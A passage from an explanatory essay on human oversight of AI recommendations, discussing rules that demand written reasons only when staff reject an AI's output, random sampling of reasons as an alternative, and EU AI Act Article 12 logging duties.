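Some organisations ask people for a written reason when they reject an AI recommendation but not when they accept one. According to press reports from 2024, UK Home Office officials using a tool for prioritising immigration cases had to explain in writing why they rejected certain recommendations, but could accept them with a click. The reports relied on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, and the Home Office's current procedure may differ, so the case needs checking before anyone treats it as established.

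A good argument for such a rule is that careless rejections make decisions worse when a tool is more accurate than its users, and a reason can reveal whether the person knew something the tool did not. Written reasons can also expose faults in the tool. If the Allegheny call workers had explained why they screened in families with low scores, someone might have noticed sooner that the tool was reading parts of the families' histories as zero.

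But the rule makes disagreeing with the software take extra time. If an explanation takes five minutes and a reviewer disagrees 12 times a week, she spends an hour a week writing explanations. She will still write one when she is certain that the software is wrong. In close cases, where an output already has the most influence, she may decide that the difference isn't worth five minutes. The explanation also puts her disagreement on file, as in the radiology experiment, while a colleague who accepts a bad recommendation leaves nothing on file to criticise.

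The rule also distorts what the office knows about its software. Managers receive explanations only from people who disagreed with a recommendation, so they can't tell whether someone accepted one after checking it or without reading the file. The explanations also don't cover wrong recommendations that everyone accepted.

Asking for a reason in every case would treat agreement and disagreement with the AI equally, but with a 90% agreement rate it would require ten times as many explanations as asking only about disagreements. A method that requires less writing is to pick one in five cases at random after the decision and ask for a short reason, whether the person agreed or disagreed. From 100 decisions, this would produce about 18 explanations of agreement and two of disagreement. Since nobody knows in advance which cases will be picked, agreeing no longer saves any writing. Another option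 is to have everyone enter a reason with their first judgment, before anyone knows whether it will match the AI's.

Reviewers should at least not have to explain why they rejected a flagged score. Otherwise a reviewer who has just learned that the 85 belongs to another family would have to justify ignoring it. The office could instead ask for a reason when the final rating moves towards a flagged score. That would make it easier to resist the score, but reviewers might also overcorrect, so the office would have to compare their ratings with those from hidden cases.

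### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already requires logs, but mainly of the system's operation. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with Article 14.

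Remote biometric identification has more specific requirements. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. In a case like Christopher Gatlin's, such a log would help a court establish which image police submitted and who looked at the match. But the log would not have to show whether the officers compared the photographs before or after they learned which man the software had selected.

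For high-risk systems in general, Article 12 does not require logs to record the user's first judgment, when she saw the output or why she made her final decision. Office A and Office B could both comply with logs that show the same 90% agreement. To measure how much its software influences people, an organisation would have to record these details itself and also hide the output in some cases.
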